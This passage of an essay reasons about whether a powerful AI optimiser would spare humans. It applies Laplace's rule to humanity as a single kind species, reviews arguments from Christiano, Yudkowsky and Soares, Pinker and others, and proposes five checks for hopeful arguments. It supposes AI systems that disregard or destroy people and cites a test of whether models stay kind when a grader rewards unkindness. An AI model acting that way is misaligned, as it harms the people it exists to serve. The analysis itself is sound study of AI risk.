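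The other part is the claim that an optimiser will not share human preferences unless something makes it do so. This claim would be weakened if AI systems that had learned nothing from people, and had never gained anything by being kind, often came to protect weaker agents even when doing so lowered their own scores. For language models, a suitable test is whether they keep treating people well when they believe the grader would reward them for doing otherwise, and whether this lasts as reinforcement learning continues. If it did, that would show that training on human writing can make an optimiser share human preferences, though it would not refute the critique in general. Højmark's experiment on o3 found the opposite, but the attempt to repeat it on Olmo 3 did not.

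### How much can one kind species tell us?

People who argue from the human case, as Christiano does, have one example of a highly intelligent species, and it is at least sometimes kind to the weak. An eighteenth-century rule due to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a way to work out how much a single example is worth. Suppose that some process produces many minds, that an unknown fraction of them are kind, and that every fraction from 0 to 1 is equally likely to begin with. If *k* of the first *n* minds are kind, the chance that the next one will be is

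(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

With no examples, the probability of kindness is one in two. After one kind example, it is two in three. Dawes's student reached the same figures using himself as a sample of one.

The rule assumes that the next mind comes from the same process. Let *q* be the chance that the process that made humans and the process that makes the other mind are alike in whatever ways matter for kindness. If they are not alike, the human example is irrelevant and the chance stays at one in two. Overall,

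P(kind) = *q* × 2/3 + (1 − *q*) × 1/2 = 1/2 + *q*/6

If *q* is 10%, the probability is just under 52%. The existence of a kind species raises it by less than two percentage points, compared with nearly 17 if the processes are certain to be alike.

Some people will think one in two is far too high a starting estimate. Someone who reasoned as if they had already met eight species, all unkind, would start at one in ten by Laplace's rule. Meeting one kind species would then raise the estimate to two in eleven, or 18%.

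| Chance that the processes are alike (*q*) | Kind, starting from 50% | Kind, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 67% | 18% |
| 50% | 58% | 14% |
| 10% | 52% | 11% |
| 0% | 50% | 10% |

The final figure depends heavily on the starting point, but the human example plays no part in choosing that starting point. Two people who agree on the starting point can disagree about how far the example should move them only if they disagree about *q*.

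Barnett and colleagues would presumably choose a high value. They point out that natural selection can act only on genes, which contain none of what an animal learns in its lifetime. Training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly, which they think makes it more like human learning. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will almost certainly condemn it too. Yudkowsky and Soares would choose a low value, because humans learn with a brain that evolution has already equipped with empathy. Training on human writing is a reason to raise *q*, though nobody knows by how much.

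A low value of *q* only returns us to our prior probability that the other mind will be kind, so it does not show that the mind will be unkind. A pessimist who is 95% sure that it will be unkind needs a separate reason to set that prior near 5%, and the number of possible unkind minds is not such a reason.

Pessimists should discount their own comparisons in the same way. Humans have driven many weaker species to extinction, but they are still a sample of one. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that evolution favoured survival and reproduction but produced creatures that crave ice cream, so training an AI to be nice may produce something equally unexpected. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, replies that AI companies can pause training, test the results and make changes, whereas no engineer could do this with evolution. He adds that it is much too early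 for sceptics to declare victory.

A comparison between very different things can be useful if their differences don't affect the point. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines ants trying to give instructions to humans. He admits that humans and ants both evolved and that AI did not. This would matter if he were predicting what an AI would want, but he is explaining why a weaker mind may be unable to imagine a stronger one's options, and how either mind came about makes little difference to that explanation.

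Researchers can sometimes measure whether a pattern found in people also appears in machines. Pinker objects that pessimists treat intelligence as a single quantity that runs from animals through humans to AI. Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that people who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, and he cites research in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI models' test scores. This is good evidence that the human pattern also holds in AI models, but nobody has yet produced a comparable result for kindness.

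### Five checks for a hopeful argument

Anyone who argues that an optimiser would spare humans should be able to answer these questions:

1. What does the optimiser want, apart from anything to do with people?
2. Would the argument work equally well for a species that the reader does not care about, such as termites?
3. Is sparing people better for the optimiser than the best other use of the same resources?
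4. If the argument relies on how humans behave, what would cause the optimiser to behave in the same way?
5. What evidence would persuade its supporters to give it up?

Matolcsi's bargain, in which future humans give an AI a few planets in return for leaving people alone, does well on most of these questions. It applies to any AI that could use the extra planets. Termites that had built a friendly superintelligence could make the same offer on behalf of termites elsewhere. Matolcsi also compares what the AI would gain with what it would lose. The argument relies on human behaviour only to predict whether successful humans would hand over the planets, and humans are the right model for that. It does badly on the last question, because nobody can observe or count the people who are supposed to be running the simulations.

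Pinker's argument about the paperclip maximiser is much worse. ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* quotes him as saying that a system that pursued one goal while oblivious to every other, such as not turning people into paperclips, would be "artificially stupid". But the other goals are ours, and the maximiser would gain nothing by its own standard from pursuing them. Few people would call a builder stupid for pouring concrete over a termite nest. Pinker doesn't compare people with other uses of their atoms, and he identifies nothing that would make the machine share our goals. No evidence could count against his argument either, since any machine that killed us would qualify as stupid.

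In the same passage, Pinker says that no technologically sophisticated society would build such a system and give it power. This is a claim about people, and we can check it by watching what AI companies do. His own surprise at how recklessly they release their products counts against it.
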